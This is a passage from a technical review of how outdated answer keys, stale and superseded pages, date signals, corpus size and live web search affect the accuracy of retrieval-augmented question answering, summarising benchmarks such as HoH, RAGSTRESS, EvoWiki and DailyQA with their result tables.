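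### Recent measurements of outdated keys

Refreshing answer keys matters because researchers still use the old ones. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks. By July 2025, the reference answer was out of date for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 37% in TriviaQA.

These figures are rough. The lookup was automatic, and reviewers judged it accurate for 89.5% of a sample, so some of the apparent changes are mistakes. The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was 64%, which is more disagreement than the 50% expected from random answers. The 24% for Natural Questions is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and Choi's finding that 49% of their questions from that dataset had changed by 2021. The two studies chose their time-sensitive questions differently, which evidently has a large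 effect on the results.

Jiang and colleagues also found that eight models gave current answers that were wrong under the old key on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The highest figure, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, is implausible because it would mean that the model gave the new answer to almost every question whose answer had changed. GPT-4o-mini was also used to help extract the "current" answers, so its own answers and the extracted ones may contain the same errors.

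Even benchmarks built for changing facts go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, combined 144 questions from three such benchmarks and checked the reference answers by hand. Of the annotation errors they found, 76% were answers that had changed since annotation, and another 10% were gold pages that no longer supported the answer. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many of the 144 questions had errors.

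A model's training date is also a limited guide to which facts it will give. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 knew about it, but when asked undated questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised this share to as much as 100%. A model can therefore have learned the new fact and still answer with the old one, perhaps because its training data mention the old one far more often.

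### Why a newer corpus can lower a score

If a benchmark is old, a newer corpus can lead a system to give an up-to-date answer that is marked wrong because the answer key is outdated. Scores should fall most for systems that follow their sources closely.

Zhang and Choi estimate that about 16.5% of Natural Questions have answers that depend on when or where they are asked. If all of these depended on time, and an outdated key took 21 points off a system's score on them, as in the test with two keys, its overall score would fall by roughly 3.5 points. The system in that test would lose much less, because it rarely updated its answers even with a new corpus. But 3.5 points is more than Tamber and colleagues gained by restoring tables, infoboxes and lists, so an outdated key could easily hide such an improvement.

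Old text has the opposite effect, raising a model's agreement with the answer key relative to its agreement with current facts. BoolQ supplies an old passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested models with and without it. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the key. With the passage, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

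A newer corpus can also hurt when the key is perfectly correct. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, put dated questions, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, to three models. The models searched either a version of the page saved soon after the date in the question or the latest version. Özer and Yıldız report separate results for questions that each model could and couldn't answer from memory. Combining the two gives these overall accuracies:

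| Model | Page saved soon after the date | Latest page |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 73% |

Later pages contain more teams and more text, so the right passage is harder to pick out. However, the test favours the earlier pages, because Özer and Yıldız kept only questions whose answer appeared in those pages. They also removed tables and lists, where a player's history might appear on a later page.

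In some fields, old questions remain answerable from a newer corpus. *Still Fresh?* (2026) took questions that programmers had asked in 2023 and 2024 about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. It split the answers into individual facts and found support for all but one in a 2025 collection of documentation and code.

### Dated questions, refreshed keys and stable facts

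Writing the date into the question keeps the answer key valid, provided the answer was right for that date. Zhang and Choi tried this in 2021 by adding phrases such as "as of 2017". Overall accuracy barely changed, from 19.4% to 18.6%, but on questions whose answers never change it fell from 44.2% to 28.8%. Training on dated questions raised overall accuracy to 23.0%. The ViAdminShift results suggest that newer models handle dates much better, though most gave fewer outdated answers when Phan and Nguyen put the date in the question than when they put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation.

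Adding dates to the passages can backfire if a model treats a page's download date as the date its facts were true. This happens when old and new versions of a page appear together, as Oh and colleagues show.

An updated answer key suits questions about the present. *PAT-Questions* keeps its questions and updates the answers. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) writes new questions from the differences between two Wikidata snapshots and checks that each has a single answer in the later snapshot. *Look It Up* (2025) rewrites older questions in the present tense and keeps those whose answers changed after the models' training data ended, so a model gets no credit for recalling the old answer.

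Once researchers update the answer key, they can no longer compare scores from different years. If a system scores 40% on one key and 35% on the next, it may have got worse, or the facts it relied on may have changed. To compare an old system with a new one, researchers have to run both again on the same key, with a corpus from the same date.

Researchers can also drop questions whose answers change. This makes scores more stable, but the test can no longer show whether a system keeps up with changing facts. Choosing which questions to drop also depends on good labels, such as those in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), for which linguists sorted questions into "evergreen" and "mutable". Under their guidelines, the answer to "How old is Yann LeCun?" should include his exact age, so that reference answer will be wrong within a year.

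## What happens when current and outdated pages are in the same corpus?

A Wikipedia snapshot has one version of each page, but a web index or a company's document store often has several, because people add new documents without deleting old ones. The corpus then contains both the current fact and the one it replaced, and the system has to choose between them.

### Why the retriever returns both versions

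Two versions of a page usually cover the same subject in mostly the same words, so they match a question almost equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Someone asking about the time limit doesn't know the number, so nothing in the question favours either version.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version number in the question is only a weak signal to vector-based retrievers, which usually return every version with a similar score. The generator then has to work out which passage applies from dates, wording or its parametric memory.

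### How a stale bridge fact misdirects the next search

Suppose a corpus has both versions of Jordan Harris's page, and someone asks in July 2025 who coaches the hockey player's team.

1. The first search returns the 2024 version, which lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the 2025 version, which lists the Boston Bruins.
2. The generator picks Columbus and searches for the Columbus coach.
3. The retriever returns the Columbus team page, which may be fully up to date.
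4. The generator names the Columbus coach.

The second search worked properly, so nothing in its result shows that the team was wrong. The team pages can also have outdated versions. If both teams have changed coach, the system could give four different answers, only one of them right. As with missing pages, the success rates of the steps multiply. If the system picks the current version 80% of the time at each of two independent steps, it gets both right 64% of the time.

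*HyperProve* (2026) traces a real case of this kind, although its first error was not a stale fact. The correct chain for a MuSiQue question ran from California to Samuel Brannan, Sacramento and Rio Linda. The system accepted Francis J. Banfield instead of Brannan, and later passages that fitted Banfield led it to New York City and then New Jersey.

*BridgeRAG* (2026) ranks passages in the second search by how well they fit both the question and the passage found in the first. This should help when the first passage is right, but it could make an outdated one more damaging.

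### How HoH collected changed facts

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built 96,124 questions from facts that changed on Wikipedia between June and November 2024.

1. They compared monthly snapshots sentence by sentence and found 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences.
2. Simple rules removed three quarters of the pairs, such as spelling corrections, common rewordings and edits that only added or only deleted text.
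3. A small language model removed 86% of the rest. They had trained it on sentence pairs that annotators labelled by hand, and it was 96.8% accurate at recognising factual changes.
4. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question for each remaining pair that the two sentences answer differently, then checked the result.

Each question comes with a current answer, an outdated answer and a dated sentence to support each of them. One question is who the current Master of the Horse is. The June 2024 page lists Lord de Mauley, and the July page lists Lord Ashton of Hyde. If a fact changed again, the newest answer became the current one and the earlier ones were kept as outdated.

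Human reviewers approved at least 98.4% of a sample of 500 questions on each of four quality criteria. But an edit to Wikipedia does not always reflect a change in the world. For example, the median income listed for the Otago region of New Zealand rises from $30,000 to $39,100 between the October and November snapshots, presumably because editors added figures from a newer census. The second step also leaves out facts that editors updated by adding a new sentence.

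### How much outdated passages cost

Ouyang and colleagues put the current and earlier versions of the articles in one corpus and tested 10,000 of the questions. A keyword search returned the current evidence among its top five documents for 87.1% of questions, and outdated evidence for 88.4%.

They then chose the passages themselves, to separate the generator's errors from the retriever's. Some passages were outdated, and others were "distracting", meaning on a similar subject but without the answer. The table compares sets of three passages, ordered by relevance. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then of wrong answers. The rest are refusals. The GPT-4o figures come from a sample of 1,000 questions.

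| Model | One current, two distracting | One current, one outdated, one distracting | One outdated, two distracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 / 4.3 | 81.1 / 14.1 | 14.0 / 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 / 4.9 | 66.9 / 18.7 | 12.4 / 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 / 4.1 | 54.5 / 19.9 | 8.3 / 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.8 / 4.4 | 78.4 / 15.1 | – |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Distracting passages did little harm by comparison, and increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Ouyang and colleagues report larger losses from outdated text because their main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so an answer that changes from right to wrong counts twice.

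Retrieving the outdated passage without the current one was worse than retrieving nothing. Without retrieval, the three open models refused most questions and answered 2% to 29% incorrectly. With the outdated passage and two distracting ones, they answered 69% to 81% incorrectly.

Every passage came with the date of its last modification, and the prompt gave the current date and asked for an up-to-date answer. The order of the passages still affected the scores, so the models did not rely on the dates alone. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.1% when the newer passage came first and 75.1% when it came second. Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.1% with the newer passage first and 70.0% with it second. GPT-4o also did better with the newer passage second, by 6 points.

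These models date from 2024. Nearly all the questions draw on a single article, so the results don't measure how often an outdated fact from a first search misdirects a second. The outdated passages are also unusually similar to the current ones, since they come from earlier versions of the same articles. Outdated information on the web comes from many sources and varies more.

### Newer models with web search

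The October 2026 study by Hu and colleagues looked at where newer search systems go wrong on their 144 questions about fast-changing facts. They distinguish three stages of failure:

- **Before retrieval**, the model writes a poor query, for example one with the wrong year.
- **During retrieval**, the query is reasonable but the search doesn't return the evidence.
- **After retrieval**, the model fails even with the evidence in front of it, because it misreads the evidence or because other text misleads it.

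To assign each failure to a stage, they first checked whether the search had found the gold pages or equivalent information. They then ran the model again with only the gold pages. If it still failed, they labelled the failure a misreading. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back and, if it then failed, labelled the failure a distraction. These labels agreed closely with human judgements (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

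GPT-5.4 scored highest, getting 70.1% correct with search and 48.6% without. The researchers analysed a set of failures and found errors after retrieval in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and 100% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They found errors at an earlier stage in 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. The groups overlap because the researchers tested the model's reading even when its search had missed a gold page.

These percentages are based on few failures. Hu and colleagues' significance tests imply 18 for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although the two models had 43 and 51 answers marked wrong. The rest were probably marking errors or outdated reference answers, which Hu and colleagues set aside first. If so, more than half of the GPT-5.4 answers marked wrong were not model errors. The 88.9% also includes misreadings and distraction by other kinds of text, so it isn't the share of failures due to outdated pages.

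A second experiment separates these causes by giving models a fixed set of documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Near-miss" pages answer a slightly different question and are often newer than the gold page. For the last column, the researchers also added invented claims and old pages with new dates, and hid the web addresses.

| Model | Gold pages only | With outdated pages | With outdated and near-miss pages | With false and redated pages too |
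|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 34.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.2 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, less than in HoH. The drop is probably smaller because these models are newer and reasoned at length before answering, and because the questions are harder, so the models had fewer correct answers to lose. For GPT-5.4-mini, the drop is only nine questions. Increasing the number of outdated pages from 5 to 20 made no significant difference on a subset of 64 questions.

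Hu and colleagues also point out that nearly all the misleading passages in HoH are older than the correct one, so a system could do well by always choosing the newest. That rule fails when near-miss pages are present. The availability of such a simple rule makes the HoH losses more striking, because the models had the dates and still often chose the older passage.

### Why finding the correction may not be enough

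In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (August 2026), Shepard tested what happens when a model has both a correction and a longer outdated text. A precomputed memory is a model's saved internal reading of a text, which it can reuse without processing the text again. Shepard also tested ordinary reading, with the outdated text and the corrections together in the prompt, so the results are relevant to retrieval too.

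Each text was about 6,000 tokens long and described invented people, projects and places. One fact in each was out of date, and the correction was among 1 to 512 short updates. Shepard kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. By design, the model therefore scores 100% when it reads the full corrected text and zero when it reads only the outdated text.

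A keyword retriever ranked the correct update first at every number of updates tested, but supplying only the top-ranked updates produced correct answers to just 28.7% of two-hop questions on average. The best method reached 35.7%, which was 64 points below the score with the full corrected text.

Outdated text and irrelevant updates in the prompt explain most of this gap. Even with a single update, the model followed the correction only 34% of the time and usually used the outdated text instead. Accuracy fell to 9% when the prompt contained 512 updates. Replacing the irrelevant updates with the same amount of text that revised nothing did much less harm, so this drop came mainly from the competing revisions, not the length of the prompt.

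The third reason is that the updates didn't identify the questions they affected. Suppose the question is where the head of a project lives, and the update states only that the project has a new head. The model has to connect the update to the question and then look up the new head's home. When Shepard reworded the updates to include the question, the model used them 93% of the time. But it also adopted a false answer 88% of the time when the update included the question, so the rewording made the model more likely to accept updates without making it better at telling true ones from false ones.

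One-hop questions were easier. Showing the model 32 updates instead of one raised the score by 17 points, and the best result came within about 20 points of the score with the full corrected text. An update can directly answer a one-hop question, but for a two-hop question it may supply only the intermediate fact needed to find the answer.

The 64-point gap is specific to this selection of questions and this small model. Before selection, the model answered only 228 of 328 questions (70%) correctly from the corrected text. In a brief check by Shepard, Qwen3-8B used corrections clearly more often. The experiment is good evidence that a model may not use the right passage even when it is ranked first, but weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

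### Stale facts and errors inserted on purpose

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested deliberately inserted errors. They turned questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into short reference documents. A language model then wrote 12 damaged versions of each document, with four types of damage at three levels of severity. Five models answered 700 questions, with five retrieved passages per question.

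The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Wrong facts" is the average across the three severity levels of one type of damage, which replaces the correct option with a plausible wrong one. The mixed corpus contains all the clean and damaged documents.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean corpus | Mixed corpus | Wrong facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 74.7 |
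| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 82.4 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 74.7 | 27.2 |

These results broadly match those of HoH. Passages that state a wrong answer do much more harm than passages that lack the right one, which lower scores by at most 5 points on average. A correct passage among the wrong ones also helps a lot, even though about 79% of the passages retrieved from the mixed corpus were damaged.

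Knowing more answers without retrieval did not make a model more resistant to wrong facts in the passages. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 without retrieval, but 45 points lower when every passage had a wrong fact.

The benchmark contains no outdated pages and uses invented errors as a proxy for stale facts. A model's memory can help it reject an invented error, but may support a stale fact that was current when its training data ended. Testing with invented errors could therefore understate the harm from stale pages. It could also overstate the harm, because a stale page may have an old date that shows it is outdated, while the benchmark's documents gave no such cue.

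Because the models had to pick a letter, the multiple-choice test can't distinguish a confident error from a guess, or give credit for an answer such as "it was Columbus until last year". Llama's 27.2% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The documents also contain the exam question and its options, which makes the right document unusually easy to find and the answer easy to copy. Since the model never has to use a fact from one passage to write a new query, the test can't show how one wrong passage affects the next search. Yang and colleagues say the benchmark isn't meant for multi-hop questions.

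### Does showing dates help?

Showing the model each page's date is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it helps is indirect. HoH included dates in every run with retrieval, so it doesn't show how the models would have done without them. Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the gold and outdated pages without changing the text, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. They conclude that models rely heavily on dates. The dates had some influence, but most correct answers stayed correct after the swap, so the models must also have used the text.

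Models can also give dates too much weight. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added artificial dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven favoured passages with newer dates, which moved the average date of the top half of the list forward by about four to fifteen months. The text of the passages was unchanged, so a wrong date can make a passage look more relevant than it is.

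### Does weighting retrieval by date help?

A retriever can prefer newer documents by adding a bonus for recency. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this formula:

score = *α* · similarity + (1 − *α*) · 0.5^(age / *h*)

Here *α* is the weight on similarity (0.7 by default), and *h* is the number of days the recency bonus takes to halve (14 by default). If two versions of a page both have a similarity of 0.9, today's version scores 0.93 and a year-old one about 0.63, so the current version ranks higher. But an unrelated page from today with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.72, so it also ranks above the year-old page. If the year-old page states a fact that hasn't changed, the retriever has ranked the right answer too low.

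Ouyang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They tested a search engine with a recency bonus; TempRALM, which adds a time score to an ordinary retriever; and the method from *MRAG* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which scores meaning and time separately. The table shows how often, in percent, the top five results included each kind of evidence. The first two rows count whole documents and the others count passages.

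| Retrieval method | Current evidence | Outdated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Keyword search with recency bonus | 70.2 | 49.5 |
| Vector search (BGE-M3) | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| TempRALM | 47.3 | 24.0 |
| MRAG | 31.8 | 5.7 |

Every method that returned less outdated evidence also returned less current evidence. The vector search could choose only from the 20 documents selected by the keyword search with the recency bonus. Those documents included the current evidence for 78.4% of questions, compared with 93.5% without the bonus. The keyword search had therefore already left out most of the current evidence that the vector search missed.

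MRAG did poorly on HoH partly because Zhang and colleagues designed it for questions that state a date, and HoH's questions don't. They had found that ordinary retrievers match dates rather than identify the period a passage covers. When they reworded the dates in one set of questions without changing the answers, the share of questions whose top passage contained the answer fell from 85.8% to 54.7%. On their own benchmark, MRAG raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 44.0% to 49.2% on one set of questions and from 60.0% to 65.8% on the other.

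The best rate of decay depends on the kind of fact. *Chronofy* (2026) found that it ranged from zero for stable medical diagnoses to a high value for political events, and that a learned rate worked better than ranking purely by recency in every experiment. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, reranking by relevance and date didn't help GPT-5.4-mini with outdated pages. It scored 62.5% with reranking and 64.6% when it read everything.

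### Does deleting superseded text help?

HoH estimates that perfect deletion could restore the 12 to 23 points lost, based on swapping the outdated passage for a merely distracting one. In Shepard's test with 512 updates, keeping only the newest update for each fact raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 9% to 22%, while sorting the updates with the newest first did not help. The gain was probably not larger because the original outdated text remained.

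Deleting outdated text requires a way to identify what has been superseded. *GVD* (2026) groups versions of the same document, and reached an F1 of 0.971 on 300 labelled pairs of documents. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection, and has the user resolve any contradiction. The second approach can catch conflicts between unrelated documents, which matters because an old fact rarely appears on only one page. For example, deleting the old version of Harris's page would leave an old Columbus squad list that still includes him.

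A system that gives fewer stale answers doesn't necessarily give more correct ones. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares retiring old statements with sorting by recency, and warns that a system can reduce its stale errors by refusing more often.

Deleting outdated pages also removes evidence about the past. Stuhlmann and colleagues instead keep every version, record the order of the versions and send each question to the relevant one. On questions about software documentation and amended British laws, recording the order scored 21 to 47 points higher than searching all the text together. Replacing the whole snapshot is simpler, but it discards the older versions.

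### When the newest page is the wrong one

For a question about the past, the right evidence is the latest change on or before the date in the question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking who was the British prime minister on 6 May 2021. The useful passage says that Boris Johnson took office on 24 July 2019. An ordinary retriever ranked a passage about Nicola Sturgeon's re-election as Scotland's first minister in May 2021 higher, because its date was closer.

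A simple remedy is to exclude documents written after the date in the question. This keeps out later facts, but it can also exclude a later page that describes the period correctly, such as a biography listing all of a player's former teams.

Recency can also mislead on questions about the present. Hu and colleagues give the example of who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. A 2026 page says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, but someone else holds the record across all winners, because sound engineers also receive the award. The newer page is correct but answers a narrower question. A republished article can also mislead by putting a new date on an old claim.

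*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) sorts questions into current, historical and timeless before deciding how to use dates. Multi-hop questions can be hard to sort this way because their steps may belong to different classes. For example, to find out who now coaches the team that Harris played for in September 2024, a system needs an old page to identify the team and a current page to identify the coach.

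## Does a newer corpus, a larger corpus or live web search solve the problem?

Researchers can replace an outdated or incomplete corpus with a newer one, add text to it or let the system search the live web. All three help with questions that a single page can answer. The gains on multi-hop questions look smaller, unless somebody adds exactly the pages the questions need, as Zhao and colleagues did with Wiki-fixed.

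### Replacing the index

Early tests of a newer corpus were encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes one that covered 82 world leaders' posts whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The researchers asked the same model who held each post, once with the Wikipedia index from each date. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each year's leaders.

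| Index | 2016 leaders | 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70 | 4 |
| December 2018 | 12 | 68 |

Nobody retrained the model between runs, so the new answers came from the new index. With the newer index, the model named an out-of-date leader in 12% of cases, perhaps because current pages often mention the previous holder of a post.

*Atlas* (2022) reports a larger test of 806 questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020. One example is which football club Theo Walcott plays for (Arsenal in 2017, Everton in 2020). The researchers first trained the model on 248 similar questions, using the answers from one of the two years.

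| Training answers | Index | Matched 2017 answers (%) | Matched 2020 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 | 57.7 | 1.5 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 10.2 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | 2017 | 50.1 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 3.5 | 60.5 |

In *Atlas*, a model trained on 2017 answers scored 53.1% on the 2020 ones when given the 2020 index, and training on 2020 answers added only 7.4 points more. In *SituatedQA*, a new corpus added only about 4 points on questions whose answers had changed. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. The *Atlas* questions follow fixed templates that the model had seen in training, while *SituatedQA* uses real Google searches. The Atlas model was also much larger.

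On an old benchmark, a newer index can lower the score. When the researchers trained Atlas on Natural Questions with five different Wikipedia dumps, exact match peaked at 64.0% with the December 2018 dump. It fell with each later dump, to 59.6% with the one from December 2021. By the rough estimate earlier, an outdated answer key might lower the score by 3.5 points, which is close to this 4.4-point drop, although rewritten or deleted passages may also have contributed.

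### Changed facts are harder than new ones

According to *BlindToChange* (2026), EvoWiki (2025) is one of several benchmarks that take their questions from differences between successive Wikipedia snapshots. It sorts facts into those that stayed the same between September 2021 and May 2024, those that changed, and those that first appeared after January 2024. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3.1 8B. "Further training" means training first on questions and answers written from the current pages, then on the pages themselves.

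| Method | Stable, one hop | Stable, multi-hop | Changed, one hop | Changed, multi-hop | New, one hop | New, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.6 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| Further training, no search | 38.6 | 28.8 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 17.3 | 22.4 |
| One search of current pages | 77.9 | 19.4 | 49.0 | 17.9 | 72.7 | 21.4 |
| Evidence supplied directly | 86.9 | 56.4 | 75.2 | 60.3 | 83.5 | 51.3 |

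For one-hop questions, searching current pages worked far better than further training, but for multi-hop questions it worked slightly worse. On stable facts, it scored lower than the model did from memory alone. The corpus contained the current versions of the gold pages, and the model answered 51% to 60% of the multi-hop questions when given the evidence directly, so the main problem was finding the evidence. The system searched only once, so an agent that can search repeatedly would probably do better.

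On one-hop questions, the model also scored lower on changed facts (49.0%) than on new ones (72.7%). If outdated answers count as correct too, the score on changed facts rises to 72.7%, so these answers account for the whole difference. Some may have come from the model's memory, and others from current pages that also mention the old fact, such as a player's former club. When the model received only the sentence with the current fact, outdated answers fell from 24% to 8%.

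Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *GrowOVER*, found a similar pattern with monthly Wikipedia snapshots. They first trained Llama 2 7B on articles from August 2023. With retrieval, the model's average F1 over the next four months was 41.8 for unchanged facts, 37.3 for new ones and 28.3 for changed ones. Retrieval raised the score by 22 to 24 points for each kind of fact, so changed facts stayed about as far behind as they were without it. Continuing to train the model every month added only 1.3 points on changed facts.

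### Adding more text

A larger corpus is more likely to contain the needed fact, but it also contains more irrelevant passages that the retriever could return. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) tests a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, several hundred times as much text as Wiki-18. The table shows Llama 2 7B's scores on two one-hop datasets.

| Text searched | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
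|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 26.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 72.6 | 34.6 |
| Whole collection | 77.0 | 34.6 |

The extra text added 4.4 points on TriviaQA but nothing on Natural Questions. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to annotators having taken the Natural Questions answers from a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot. Better ranking could have raised both scores. When the researchers used the reference answers to move the most useful passages to the top, the results were notably better than with a real ranking model, so the collection contained useful passages that the system wasn't finding.

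The gains from more text shrink quickly. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, split 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and added them to the index one at a time. These are exact match scores on Natural Questions for three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Parts in the index | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
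| 2 | 19.5 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 12 | 25.1 | 34.9 | 37.7 |

The two larger models had already made about nine tenths of their total gain with five parts. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher with three parts (34.3%) than the 14-billion-parameter model did with one (32.5%), so more text can partly make up for a smaller model.

Ning and colleagues attribute the gains to coverage. As the index grew, the retrieved text contained the reference answer more often, while the models' success relative to that rate stayed about the same. They measured coverage by checking whether the retrieved text contained the answer string, which tends to overstate coverage.

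Adding irrelevant text to a corpus can lower scores. When *EvoWiki* added 370,000 random Wikipedia articles to its corpus of about 15,000 gold documents, Llama lost 5 to 9 points on one-hop questions and about 3 on multi-hop ones. *FormBench* (2026), which covers patents, increased the number of irrelevant passages from about 23,000 to 749,000. All ten retrieval models then ranked the relevant passages lower. The ranking score of one of them, OpenAI's text-embedding model, fell from 0.497 to 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1.

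The ranking of systems may be less sensitive to corpus size. *BrowseComp-Plus* enlarged its collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million, and the systems it compared stayed in the same order.

### The same score with different answers

An average score can hide changes to individual answers, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured this in August 2026 by expanding a web index from one part to seven. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash 400 questions from Natural Questions, with eight retrieved documents for each. Exact match fell by only 1.50 points.

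A language model can also give different answers when nothing has changed. To allow for this, Ning and Li asked every question twice with each index and had another language model judge which answers meant the same thing. The judge saw neither the reference answers nor which index each answer came from. They calculated:

excess change = disagreement between indexes − disagreement within the same index

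Each of the 400 questions has two answers from the small index and two from the large one. That allows four comparisons per question between answers from different indexes and two between answers from the same index, or 1,600 and 800 in total.

- Between indexes, 338 of 1,600 pairs disagreed, which is 21.125%.
- Within the same index, 87 of 800 pairs disagreed, which is 10.875%.
- The excess is 21.125 − 10.875 = 10.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.2 to 13.4.

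Asking each question only once with each index and counting every difference would have made the effect look about twice as large as it is. The 10.25 points are the difference between two disagreement rates, not the share of questions whose answers changed. A separate count found 40 questions (10%) for which each index's two answers agreed with each other but with neither answer from the other index.

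Most of these changes did not affect the exact-match score, because for 35 of the 40 questions none of the four answers matched the reference. Some of those answers were probably correct but longer than the reference. Across all 400 questions, 46 of 800 paired answers went from matching the reference to not matching it, and 34 went the other way. The net loss of 12 matches out of 800 is the 1.50-point drop.

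Some of the changes were corrections. When asked twice with each index who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the model answered "unknown" both times with the small index and gave the right answer, Polly Walker, both times with the large one. Other changes depended on how the model interpreted the question. A question about the top three horses in the Grand National gave no year, and the model listed the 2013 result with the small index and the 2019 result with the large one.

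All seven parts of the index came from the same frozen web collection, so adding them made the index larger but not newer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many answers a newer snapshot would change. It also tested only one order of adding the parts. Because it ran a single search per question, it doesn't show whether further searches would add to the changes or correct them.

Other tests by Ning and Li support the main finding, but the size of the effect varies. On 200 TriviaQA questions, the excess was only 2.1 points and exact match rose by 1.25. With a second DeepSeek model and 100 of the original questions, the excess was 8.75 points and exact match rose by 3.

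The small fall in exact match seems to conflict with the gains Ning and colleagues found from enlarging a web index, but the systems differed in several ways. The 2025 system selected the best chunks from the retrieved documents, while the 2026 system supplied up to 1,200 characters of each document. The DeepSeek model also scored higher with no retrieval (17.6%) than with the largest index (15.1%), so it had less to gain from this text than the small Qwen models.

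### Searching the live web

Live search gives a system access to newer and more varied pages. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) tested it on facts that can change from day to day, such as LeBron James's career points total, which rose from 41,472 to 41,509 and then 41,540 in the first five days of February 2025. Cheng and Dou wrote questions from changes to Wikipedia infoboxes and used the page history to find the right answer for any date.

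They put the questions to Qwen2.5-72B with results from the search engine DuckDuckGo. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference.

| Text supplied to the model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Search engine's short extracts | 26.3 |
| Full text of the pages | 47.9 |
| Most relevant chunks of the pages | 50.2 |
| Same, with the date added to the search query | 39.2 |
| Most relevant chunks, reordered by date | 31.1 |

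Live search quadrupled the score, but the model still got half the questions wrong. It answered 69.3% correctly when the fact stopped changing after the week in question, but only 30.2% when the fact kept changing. One difficulty is that search engines return current pages, so a later search may find a total from after the question date.

These scores are low, given that Cheng and Dou kept only questions for which DuckDuckGo had found the right Wikipedia page among its top ten results. Text extraction may partly explain the low scores. The answers came from infoboxes, and the tool they used to extract each page's main text may have dropped some of those boxes, much as the software behind Wiki-18 did.

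Adding dates to the search queries made the results worse. Cheng and Dou suggest that the search engine misunderstood the longer queries, and that the date a page was modified often differs from the date its facts were true. All the questions are one-hop, so they don't test how well live search finds a chain of pages.

### Removed, redirected and blocked pages

A saved corpus keeps pages that may later disappear from the live web. *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), sampled almost a million web pages that an archive had saved between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% were no longer accessible. The share was 38% for pages saved in 2013 and about one in five for pages saved in 2021.

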